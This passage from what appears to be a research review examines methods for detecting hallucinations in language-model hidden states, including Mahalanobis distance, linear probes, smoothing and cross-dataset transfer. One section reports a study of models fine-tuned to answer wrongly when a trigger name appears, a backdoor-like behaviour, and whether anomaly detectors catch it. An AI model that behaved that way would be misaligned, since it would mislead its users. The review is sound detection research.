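Gupta and Buscaldi chose layers where the average hidden states of correct and hallucinated tokens differed most in direction. A randomly chosen set of layers gave a better F1 for span starts, 0.44 against 0.35, but a lower AUROC (0.854). The comparison used one random set and one training run, but it gives little support for choosing layers this way.

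### Four rules applied to one span

Suppose the six false tokens in an answer have these scores: "Edinburgh" 9, "," 3, "where" 2, "she" 2, "taught" 3 and "chemistry" 2. Correct tokens in the same answer score about 2, and the alarm threshold is 4.

| Rule | Score | Text marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the span | 3.5 | None |
| Maximum of the span | 9 | All six tokens |
| First token of the span | 9 | All six tokens |
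| Each token separately | 9, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | "Edinburgh" |

The mean misses the error because the later tokens dilute it, as they do within a claim. The maximum and first-token rules succeed here only because the example supplies the span's boundaries. Without those boundaries, the maximum is 9 for any stretch of text that contains "Edinburgh", including the whole biography. The first-token rule must be given the span's start and does not identify its end. Searching for the stretch with the highest mean would select "Edinburgh" alone.

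Scoring each token separately needs no boundaries, but here it has a recall of only 1/6, which gives an F1 of 0.29 despite perfect precision. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 also marks the comma and "taught", which raises F1 to 0.67 but splits the span in two. The lower threshold would also flag any correct token that scored 3. Because "chemistry" has a normal score, any threshold low enough to mark it would also mark normal text.

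A detector therefore needs more than the token's own score to find where the span ends. *Ask a Local* (2025) selects words that score well above the answer's average, then prompts a language model to propose a complete unit around each one, such as a name or a clause. In the example, the model's proposal would determine whether the span stops at "Edinburgh" or continues to "chemistry".

### Using neighbouring tokens

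Neighboring words also provide information, because hallucinated tokens come in runs. Itkin found that after a hallucinated word in RAGTruth, the next word was also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct word. Itkin's detector uses features of the text, scores from an entailment model and word probabilities from a small outside language model, rather than the generating model's hidden states.

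Classifying each word separately gave an AUROC of 0.730. A recurrent network that read the whole sequence in both directions reached 0.840, but only 0.791 when Itkin shuffled the words in training and testing. Word order therefore accounts for nearly half of the gain. Despite ranking words well, the network located span boundaries poorly, with a span-level F1 of 0.39, against 0.59 for a much larger fine-tuned encoder.

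Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, combine hidden states with an explicit smoothing step. Their detector checks answers against source documents, on the theory that supported tokens should respond more coherently to those documents than hallucinated ones do:

1. Run an open model on the question and answer twice, with and without the source documents.
2. For each answer token, subtract the final-layer hidden state without the documents from the one with them.
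3. Subtract an attention-weighted average of the same differences at earlier answer tokens. This allows for facts that reached the token through earlier parts of the answer.
4. Feed the results of steps 2 and 3 to a classifier trained on token labels, which gives each token a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1.
5. Smooth the scores along the answer.

The last step considers every possible sequence of labels $z_i$, where 1 means hallucinated, and gives each sequence the weight

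$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}\phi_i(z_i)\prod_{i=1}^{T-1}\rho(z_i,z_{i+1}).$$

Here $\phi_i(1)=s_i$ and $\phi_i(0)=1-s_i$. The factor $\rho$ is 0.993 if two neighbouring labels match and 0.007 if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the sequences that label it hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all sequences.

A span in the middle of an answer needs two label changes, which together reduce its weight by a factor of (0.993/0.007)², or about 20,000. Suppose six consecutive tokens score 0.9, except the fourth, which scores 0.4, and the text around them scores almost zero. After smoothing, all six score between about 0.6 and 0.7, so the fourth token no longer splits the span. But a single token that scores 0.99 among low-scoring neighbours falls to about 0.005. This amount of smoothing could erase a wrong birth year, or a span that scores high only at its first token. Furumai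 and colleagues also show a case in which smoothing merged separate hallucinated fragments into one long span.

The next table gives average precision, which is close to PR-AUC, on RAGTruth's questions. Each cell has three figures, which come from reading the answers with Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The RAGLens detector breaks hidden states into many rarely active features and classifies those.

| Detector | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
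|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.39 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
| RAGLens | 0.43 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
| CORTEX | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.55 |

The study's main comparison overstates CORTEX's lead because it smooths CORTEX but not the other methods. When both are smoothed, CORTEX's lead over RAGLens on Mistral shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. On HalluRAG, a second dataset with sentence-level labels, smoothed RAGLens is ahead on two of the three models. Smoothing would be easy to add to a density detector once its distances were converted into probabilities, but that conversion requires labelled tokens.

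### Training a model to mark tokens

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of labelled tokens by having four language models mark errors in math solutions. They combined the marks, weighting each model's by its reliability, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict the combined marks. The detector scores every token, and consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5 form a span.

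On four math benchmarks, the smallest detector had a token-level F1 of 61% to 65% on solutions with errors, compared with 51% to 56% for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 64% to 69%. It wrongly flagged about 1% to 4% of tokens in error-free solutions, while the smallest flagged 5% to 11%.

These scores are well above the RAGTruth results, but the tasks are very different. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels, and the F1 excludes solutions without errors, so it doesn't count false alarms on them. The detector trained on math scored only 41% to 49% on code from the model that wrote its training solutions. Adding code to the training data raised the scores to 70% to 74%. CORTEX and Min and colleagues' detector were both trained on token labels, so their success doesn't show that hallucinated tokens lie far from a reference set.

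### What a span-level density test would need

RAGTruth has most of the material needed. Four of its six models have public weights, so a researcher could run the original prompts and responses through them and record every hidden state. Mistral 7B alone has 1,012 responses without hallucinations. At the corpus average of 131 words, they would provide more than 130,000 reference vectors for estimating a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix. Responses to the same source text share names and facts, so they should all go into the same set, either reference or test.

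The test should report AUROC for each position in a span, at every layer, comparing hallucinated tokens with correct ones from the same response. The two groups should be matched by word type, because spans often start with a name or a number, which can score high even when correct. Scoring the token just before each span would show whether a high score reflects the model's uncertainty or the error itself.

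The tokens just after each span also need checking, since the distance might stay high after the false text ends. To measure how accurately the score marks boundaries, a researcher would set a threshold on separate responses and compute a span-level F1 with partial credit. The minimum baselines would be entropy and a rule that flags the whole response.

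## Does an error show up as low density, or only to a trained classifier?

Hidden states can contain information about an error without lying far from the hidden states of correct text. A density score measures only that distance, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples which differences matter. Probes usually find the information, even in averaged vectors on which Mahalanobis distance (MD) does no better than chance. Nearly all the density methods that work well also use labels, so it is hard to say how much of their success comes from low density itself.

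### One error, two detectors

Suppose the hidden states of correct answers follow a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and those of wrong answers follow a Gaussian with the same spread but a mean 3 standard deviations away along one direction. A linear classifier that has learned this direction scores each answer by its position along it. For two normal distributions with equal variance and means $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $d = 3$, the AUROC is about 0.98.

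The same shift adds only 3² = 9 to the average MD of a wrong answer. MD varies across ordinary answers with a standard deviation of about 91, so wrong answers score on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher, and the AUROC is about 0.53. For MD to reach an AUROC of 0.98, the shift would have to exceed 16 standard deviations instead of 3.

The two scores are linked whenever correct and wrong answers have the same covariance $\Sigma$. If their means are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_e$, the best linear classifier separates them by $\Delta$ standard deviations, where

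$$\Delta^2 = (\mu_e-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_e-\mu_c).$$

This is also the MD from one mean to the other, and it is the amount by which an error raises the average score. In $d$ dimensions, the two AUROCs are therefore

$$\text{linear: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{MD: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right) \text{ approximately.}$$

The table applies these formulas. The last column assumes that 512 directions contain the whole difference and that the detector ignores the rest.

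| Best linear classifier | MD, 4,096 dimensions | MD, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

A probe can therefore detect errors very well even when the density score is nearly useless. Averaging per-token scores narrows the gap if an error affects the whole response. If 100 otherwise independent tokens all shift by 3 standard deviations, their average MD rises by 9 and the standard deviation of that average falls to about 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

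Density detects errors better than a linear classifier when errors move hidden states in many unrelated directions rather than a common one. Suppose correct and wrong answers have the same mean, but the wrong ones spread 1% more widely in every direction. No linear classifier can exceed an AUROC of 0.5, because the two groups have the same average along every direction. MD adds up the extra spread across all 4,096 directions, so it averages about 82 higher for wrong answers and reaches an AUROC of 0.74.

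### What trained classifiers find

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, a probe that many later studies use as a baseline. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The probe takes a language model's hidden states for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained separate versions on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B. To check that the probe had learned more than the subject matter, they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

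Later comparisons suggest that a straight boundary separates true from false statements about as well as the curved boundaries a neural network can learn. Aiersilan trained linear probes and SAPLMA-style networks on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. Lee and colleagues found differences of at most 0.002 between logistic regression and a 256-unit network. In their tests, SAPLMA's original design averaged 0.919, while logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights averaged 0.952.

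The success of linear probes suggests that errors shift hidden states in a common direction. Lee and colleagues found that the means of right and wrong answers were 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along the line joining them, which accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, the AUROC of an unpenalised logistic regression fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They didn't test MD, but if right and wrong answers had equal covariances, an AUROC of 0.952 for a linear classifier would correspond to only about 0.52 for MD.

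It is less certain that the covariances are equal. Lee and colleagues compared the 20 largest variances in each group, found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and concluded that the signal is a shift in the mean rather than a difference in spread. But correlation ignores overall scale. If every variance were 2% larger for wrong answers, the correlation would be 1, and MD would reach the 0.74 of the earlier example. The comparison also omits thousands of smaller variances, whose directions count just as much in MD. The study therefore gives good evidence for a shift in the mean but only weak evidence against a difference in density.

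It also used right and wrong answers that the benchmarks supplied, and the direction it found on TruthfulQA didn't work on a model's own answers. A model's own mistakes might scatter more than supplied ones, which would favour a density score, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Averaged vectors still contain the signal

The failure of mean-pooled MD could mean that averaging destroys the information about errors. *Grounding Probes* gives strong evidence that it doesn't. The method checks whether a response has support in the passages supplied with the question:

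1. Give the passages, question and finished response to an "observer", a language model that need not have written the response.
2. Average the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a layer near the middle.
3. Rescale each dimension to have the same variance, then keep the 512 principal components with the largest variance.
4. Apply a logistic regression trained on labelled responses.

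The training data were 15,090 annotated responses from RAGTruth. On 2,700 test responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. In a separate comparison, averaging beat the second-to-last token by 0.100 to 0.123, even when each readout used its best layer.

Some of this performance comes from pooling responses from models with different hallucination rates, which range from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B in the test set. A detector therefore gains by recognising which kind of response it is scoring. The 14B probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each of the six models that wrote the responses. Response length explains less of the performance. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 when compared only among responses of similar length.

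The study also shows that a classifier can easily overfit these vectors, even though they contain the information it needs. With all 5,120 dimensions and default settings, the 14B probe scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set. Keeping 512 components raised the test score to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well without discarding any dimensions, with AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers.

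MD would probably still perform poorly if restricted to the same 512 components. If supported and unsupported responses had equal covariances, a linear AUROC of 0.89 would correspond to an MD AUROC of about 0.53. MD would give all 512 components equal weight, while the regression can give more weight to the few that distinguish the two groups.

The probe detected unsupported content better than asking the model directly did. When the researchers asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, its probability of answering "yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. The probe on the same observer scored at least 0.166 higher. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might improve the observers' results.

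*Grounding Probes* doesn't compute a density score, and it defines errors by comparison with supplied text. The two studies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B allow a closer comparison between density and a trained classifier. On averaged vectors, MD mostly did no better than chance in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, while the SAPLMA-style network that Stacey's group trained on six of the same datasets did clearly better. Averaging may still hide small local errors, but the averaged vectors contain a signal that distance from a single Gaussian doesn't detect.

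### Density in models trained to misbehave

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, test density scores on a problem that suits them better, in which a model switches to a different way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text.

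The model gives Bob's wrong answers because it was trained to, regardless of what it would otherwise have answered, so the anomaly here is not a hallucination.

The researchers estimated the mean and covariance at each layer from easy questions with four Alice-like names. They then tested whether MD could distinguish Bob from Alice on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. They changed the names and the difficulty so that the detector couldn't succeed just by matching familiar prompts. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob.

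MD had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but AUROC varied widely between tasks. Across all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on Llama, the mean was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks. It was close to 0.5 on city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on both.

MD's Gaussian assumption doesn't seem to be its main limitation. Local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, doesn't make that assumption, yet its average AUROCs were only slightly higher, at 0.846 and 0.762. Its results also correlated at 0.97 with MD's across layers and datasets, so the more flexible density estimate found and missed much the same anomalies.

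The detectors also responded to Bob's presence rather than specifically to wrong answers. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues scored cases where Alice and Bob agree separately from cases where they disagree.

| Model | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

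MD worked slightly better when the answers were the same. That is useful for detecting a change in a model's behaviour, but a hallucination detector with this property would flag many correct answers.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment with images shows that a distance can respond to something that has little to do with the answer. They classified images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, with 94.1% accuracy using only nine directions, the same accuracy as with all 512. The other 503 directions gave only 20.5% accuracy but were the best at detecting unfamiliar images.

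Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the Alice and Bob hidden states were:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups combined. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simple case suggests why the boundary lies there. If hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, $S = 0.01$ would mean a gap of 6.4 standard deviations between the two means. That gap would add 41 to MD and give it an AUROC of only about 0.63, while a linear classifier trained on labels would be almost perfect. At $S = 0.1$, the gap would be about 20 standard deviations, and MD would be almost perfect too. Real hidden states vary unequally, so this case may match the boundary partly by luck.

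The 0.01 boundary doesn't transfer directly to the hallucination studies, because they define separation differently. Wang and colleagues reported a Fisher separation of 0.0185 after cutting answers short, using the variance between groups. For two groups of equal size, that variance is a quarter of the squared gap in Johnston and colleagues' formula. Aiersilan's ratio doesn't square the gap.

### How much of the work do the labels do?

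Supervised density methods may work because distance is a compact feature that lets a small model learn from few examples, or their accuracy may come mostly from training on labels, with distance adding little.

A regression with fewer inputs has less opportunity to overfit. A 32-layer model with 4,096-dimensional states produces about 131,000 numbers per token. Using one distance per layer reduces these to 32, and Vazhentsev and colleagues' regression reduces those to ten. Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage for small classifiers. With 200 labelled examples or fewer, a classifier restricted to three directions beat logistic regression on the full vectors, but the full vectors were better from 500 examples upwards.

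Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the methods on datasets that were not in the training data. On MMLU, HUQ-SATRMD, which combines the distances with sequence probability, had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for sequence probability alone and −0.10 for SAPLMA. The training data contained no multiple-choice questions, so this is good evidence that the distances captured something general. But on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the combination's PRR was within 0.04 of sequence probability's, which suggests that the distances contributed little there. SAPLMA's score is weak evidence against probes, because the same kind of probe did much better when Stacey's group trained it.

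The case for the labels starts with the reference set. Keeping only correct responses improved the token-level distances throughout, and a short calculation shows how much a filter can matter. Suppose wrong answers lie $\delta$ standard deviations from correct ones along one direction, and a share $p$ of the reference answers are wrong. The reference mean then lies $p\delta$ from the correct answers and $(1-p)\delta$ from the wrong ones. Ignoring the small change in covariance, a wrong answer's MD exceeds a correct one's by

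$$(1-p)^2\delta^2 - p^2\delta^2 = (1-2p)\,\delta^2 .$$

When 30% of the reference set is errors, the difference falls to 40% of its full value. At 50% it disappears, and at 70% the correct answers look more suspicious than the wrong ones. So the filter on the reference set can determine which answers count as normal, even when a method never trains a classifier.

Adding a second reference set made of errors goes further. If both sets share a covariance, the difference between the two distances is

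$$\mathrm{MD}_c(h)-\mathrm{MD}_e(h) = 2(\mu_e-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}.$$

The squared terms in $h$ cancel, so the difference is a linear classifier. In the first example, it would have an AUROC of 0.98, while the distance to the correct answers alone has 0.53. The score now depends only on which group an answer is closer to, not on whether errors are unusual.

PALE, from Li and colleagues, is a method of this type, although it gives each set its own covariance. On all four datasets, it beat a classifier trained directly on Llama's hidden states. Li and colleagues argue that neural classifiers tend to overfit on hidden states, which they describe as sparse and relatively low-dimensional. That would support the compact-feature interpretation. But PALE needs truthful and hallucinated examples just as the classifier does, so its better result doesn't show that density can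 replace labels. The paper also doesn't describe the classifier's settings, and *Grounding Probes* found that settings alone could raise a probe's score from 0.80 to about 0.90.

Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, make the most direct claim that hallucinations lie in low-density regions. Their detector, PCNET, uses a small neural network to compress the last token's final-layer state to 128 dimensions. It then estimates the compressed state's probability density with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can represent complicated distributions exactly. On CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across four models, but on TruthfulQA it ranged from 0.66 to 0.81.

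PCNET trains on 250 factual and 250 hallucinated states. One term of its training objective raises the density of the factual states, and another pushes each hallucinated state's log-density at least 5 below that of a factual one. The same objective also trains the network that compresses the states, so that network can move hallucinated states into a low-density region even if they didn't start there. Nielsen and colleagues don't test a version trained without hallucinated examples. Their results show that labels can produce a space in which errors have low density, but don't establish whether errors have low density in the model's own hidden states.

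Some of their errors may also be unusually easy to detect. In one TriviaQA example, the incorrect answer to "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS". A detector could flag this answer because a city doesn't fit the question, without any information about Tudor history.

A fair test would use a model's own graded answers and compare five detectors on the same tokens and layers:

| Detector | What the labels determine |
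|---|---|
| MD to an unfiltered reference set | Nothing |
| MD to correct answers only | The reference set |
| MD to correct answers minus MD to wrong ones, with a shared covariance | Both reference sets |
| Regression on layer distances from an unfiltered set | The weight of each layer |
| Penalised logistic regression on the hidden states | The weight of each dimension |

The first two reference sets should contain equal numbers of vectors, so that the filter doesn't also change how well the detector estimates the covariance. If errors lie in regions of low density, the distance to correct answers should do nearly as well as logistic regression. If errors mainly share a direction, that distance should perform close to chance, while the difference of distances and logistic regression should both do well.

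The regression on layer distances needs its own control. A researcher could replace each layer's distance with the squared length of the hidden state after a random projection, then fit the same regression. If the random features worked as well, the regression's success would come from the labels, not from the distances. Repeating the test with 50 to 2,000 labelled answers, and on datasets missing from the training data, would check the compact-feature interpretation. If that interpretation is correct, the distances should beat the full hidden states when labels are few or come from a different task.

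## Do the findings on position and layer hold for other tasks and models?

The evidence that per-token Mahalanobis distance (MD) works best in the middle layers comes from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so it may not hold elsewhere. Researchers have tested trained probes more widely, and in larger models these tend to work best nearer the final layer. The best token position also varies between tasks, and detectors often lose much of their accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on.

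### Testing on an unseen dataset

Vazhentsev and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and trained on 400 examples from each of the others, all graded by AlignScore. They ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B only. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on each held-out dataset.

| Held-out dataset | Sequence probability | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
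| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

HUQ-SATRMD had the best mean rank of the eight methods tested, at 1.71. Sequence probability followed at 2.29 and SATRMD+MSP at 3.00. SAPLMA and Factoscope, both supervised detectors that use internal states, tied for last at 7.00.

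The winning method includes sequence probability, and the comparison has no result for the distances alone, so we can't tell how well density works by itself. HUQ-SATRMD beats sequence probability by 0.06 on average, but by less than 0.01 without MMLU. SATRMD+MSP scores slightly below sequence probability on average, possibly because its learned layer weights don't suit a new task. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared layers and pooling methods only when training and testing on the same dataset, so we can't tell which layer or pooling method transfers best.

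Oddly, HUQ-SATRMD did better on MMLU without MMLU training data than with it (0.77 against 0.61). Answer format might explain part of its success, because a response that isn't one of the option letters is wrong and probably unusual. If 500 of 1,000 answers were wrong and 200 of those broke the format, a detector that flagged only the 200 would have a PRR of 0.32. Repeating the test only on responses that are valid option letters would show how much the format contributes.

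PALE, which compares an answer's distances to truthful and hallucinated examples, has a reported average AUROC of about 72% across datasets. It doesn't use sequence probability, so this result tests distances more directly. But PALE was evaluated on different datasets, and an AUROC can't be compared directly with a PRR.

### Benchmarks that reveal the answer

Some benchmarks make detection too easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, not including MD, on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector can then succeed by picking up the wording of the supplied text, even if the hidden states carry no information about the model's own errors.

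As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored answers by text similarity, without using hidden states. This gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

They also re-ran their own probe, DRIFT, on HaluEval questions with answers that the model generated itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This probe uses the change in averaged hidden states between upper layers and is a different detector from the DRIFT in the earlier layer comparison.

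The re-run is better evidence than the text control. As printed, the control's formula compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one, so it would give both answers the same score. The actual calculation presumably compares each answer with the correct one, but a real detector doesn't have the correct answer. A high control score therefore shows that the answers differ in wording, but not that a particular detector used the difference. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, even though the prompt revealed the answer.

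The SAPLMA and DRIFT probes held up best. On HaluBench, which doesn't put the answers in the prompt, both had an AUROC of 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter model and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. EigenScore scored 0.50 and HaloScope 0.67. The text control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so the probes' 0.91 is about 0.14 higher than wording alone achieves. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu elsewhere put the text control near 0.50 for datasets of this kind.

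In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.47 on RAGTruth, where *Grounding Probes* had reached 0.88 to 0.89. They used only 500 responses and tested on 100 of them, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. None of the six models that wrote RAGTruth's responses is among the twelve they tested, so if the tested models wrote new responses, the original labels would not apply. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that hidden states are uninformative on RAGTruth.

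Aiersilan and Lee's group both used answers supplied by benchmarks, so differences in wording may have raised their scores and influenced which layers scored highest. This artifact affects the per-token MD results and the exact-answer token tests less, because they used answers that the models wrote themselves.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results also suggest that the choice of tokens matters little for some trained probes. SAPLMA, which uses the last token at one layer, averaged 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.706 on TruthfulQA across the twelve models. A variant of DRIFT that combines averaged hidden states from several upper layers did about as well, with averages of 0.883 and 0.718. HaMI, which learns which tokens to use, did slightly worse than SAPLMA on the 70-billion-parameter model's HaluBench answers (0.87 against 0.91) and much worse on TruthfulQA (0.61 against 0.75).

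The same tokens and layers can work on several datasets, but a detector trained on one dataset may not transfer to another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, the 30 combinations averaged an AUROC of 0.504, which is close to chance. The probe used the same tokens and layers each time, so the patterns it learned from them were specific to the training dataset.

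### Length, style and answer format

Even when a model writes its own answers, differences in their form can make a token position look informative. Suppose 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones hit the length limit and stop mid-sentence. A last-token detector that recognised only these cut-off answers would have an AUROC of 0.65. In Wang and colleagues' test, cutting the answers after the first sentence improved detection, so the length limit probably doesn't explain why their last-token scores worked.

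Detection at the exact-answer token could benefit from a different shortcut. If questions with numerical answers are harder, a detector can do well by giving numbers high hallucination scores. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same type, such as years with years, would remove this advantage. With averaged vectors, distances can also depend on how many tokens were averaged.

The text is the same at every layer, so a text-only control can't show whether wording explains a difference between layers. Some layers may represent the wording more clearly than others. Cheng and colleagues found that information about specific words tends to return in late layers, so cues from individual words should help detection more there than in middle layers. Such cues are therefore an unlikely explanation for the middle-layer advantage of per-token MD, but they might explain why the last layer did best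 on Gemma's MMLU answers. Broader features of style could still be easiest to detect in the middle layers.

A researcher could check for these effects by matching right and wrong answers on length, final token and answer type, then comparing the layers and positions again. If a layer or position lost its advantage after matching, that advantage probably came from the form of the answers.

### Summaries, reasoning and tool calls

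The task can matter more than the choice of tokens. Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It didn't include MD, and most of its hidden-state detectors used the last layer, often averaging over tokens. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.67 on news summaries but 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls, where the model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The gap between the two tasks was at least 0.23 for each model. By comparison, switching from the last token to the exact-answer token raised AUROC by at most 0.18 in Orgad and colleagues' results.

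Comparing SAPLMA with MIND gives a rough test of whether adding the last token helps. Both detectors trained a small neural network on the final layer with the same labels, but SAPLMA used the benchmark's default averaged states, while MIND used both the average and the last token. Averaged over all datasets and models, AUROC was 0.755 for SAPLMA and 0.753 for MIND.

On TheoremQA, a set of science and math problems, MIND beat SAPLMA on all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09. On GSM8K, SAPLMA was ahead on three of the four. Both datasets have long solutions that end with the answer, so MIND's lead on TheoremQA is hard to attribute to the last token being more useful in such solutions. The two networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

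EigenScore's developers used the last token at the middle layer, but Li and colleagues' benchmark averaged the tokens at the last layer. EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA was 0.80 in the original study and between 0.57 and 0.65 in the benchmark. Most of this drop probably wasn't caused by the change in token and layer, because lexical similarity, which uses no hidden states, also fell, from about 0.75 to between 0.56 and 0.70. But EigenScore also lost its original lead of about 0.05 over lexical similarity, and the change may be partly responsible for that.

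### From English to Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether hallucination detectors transfer between English and Arabic on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small network on token probabilities and on how hidden states and attention change between layers. They averaged these features over all the generated tokens and drew them from layers throughout the model, so the study can't show which token positions or individual layers work best.

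The first two rows below use TruthfulQA and its Arabic translation. The last two use that translation and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.58 (Arabic version) |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 0.63 (English version) |
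| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 0.68 (HalluScore) |
| HalluScore | 0.68 | 0.70 (Arabic TruthfulQA) |

Changing the language reduced performance by 0.12 to 0.14, while changing the dataset within Arabic reduced it by at most 0.07. The effect of changing the language varied widely between models. Training on English instead of Arabic reduced Silma's AUROC on Arabic TruthfulQA from 0.79 to 0.43, but Phi-4-mini's stayed at 0.78. The HalluScore figures are less reliable because some models answered very few of its questions correctly. For Phi-4-mini, the test set contained only nine correct answers.

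In example answers, Alansari and colleagues found that hidden states changed gradually through most of each model and then sharply in the last few layers. Correct and hallucinated answers diverged mainly in the upper layers, and only in some models. These findings don't contradict the middle-layer results for MD, because they concern how a state changes between layers, while MD measures its distance from a reference set.

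A change of language could also harm MD directly. Suppose every Arabic hidden state is displaced by the same vector $s$ from where a comparable English state would lie. With an English reference set, its distance becomes

$$\mathrm{MD}(h+s)=\mathrm{MD}(h)+2s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)+s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the middle term varies. If the displacement is 100 standard deviations, the middle term has a standard deviation of 200, more than twice the score's usual 91 for a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian. An error that adds 100 to the score would then stand out by about 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.1. Estimating a new mean from ungraded Arabic answers would remove the shift but wouldn't correct a difference in covariance. The size of the shift may vary by layer, so the best layer could also change with the language.

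### Larger models, long reasoning and labels

Most of the evidence on tokens and layers comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and from fairly short answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test very large models because they lacked the computing resources. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested single-layer versions of their probe on averaged hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

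| Depth | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 40% | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 60% | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 70% | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 80% | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 85% | 0.711 | 0.898 |

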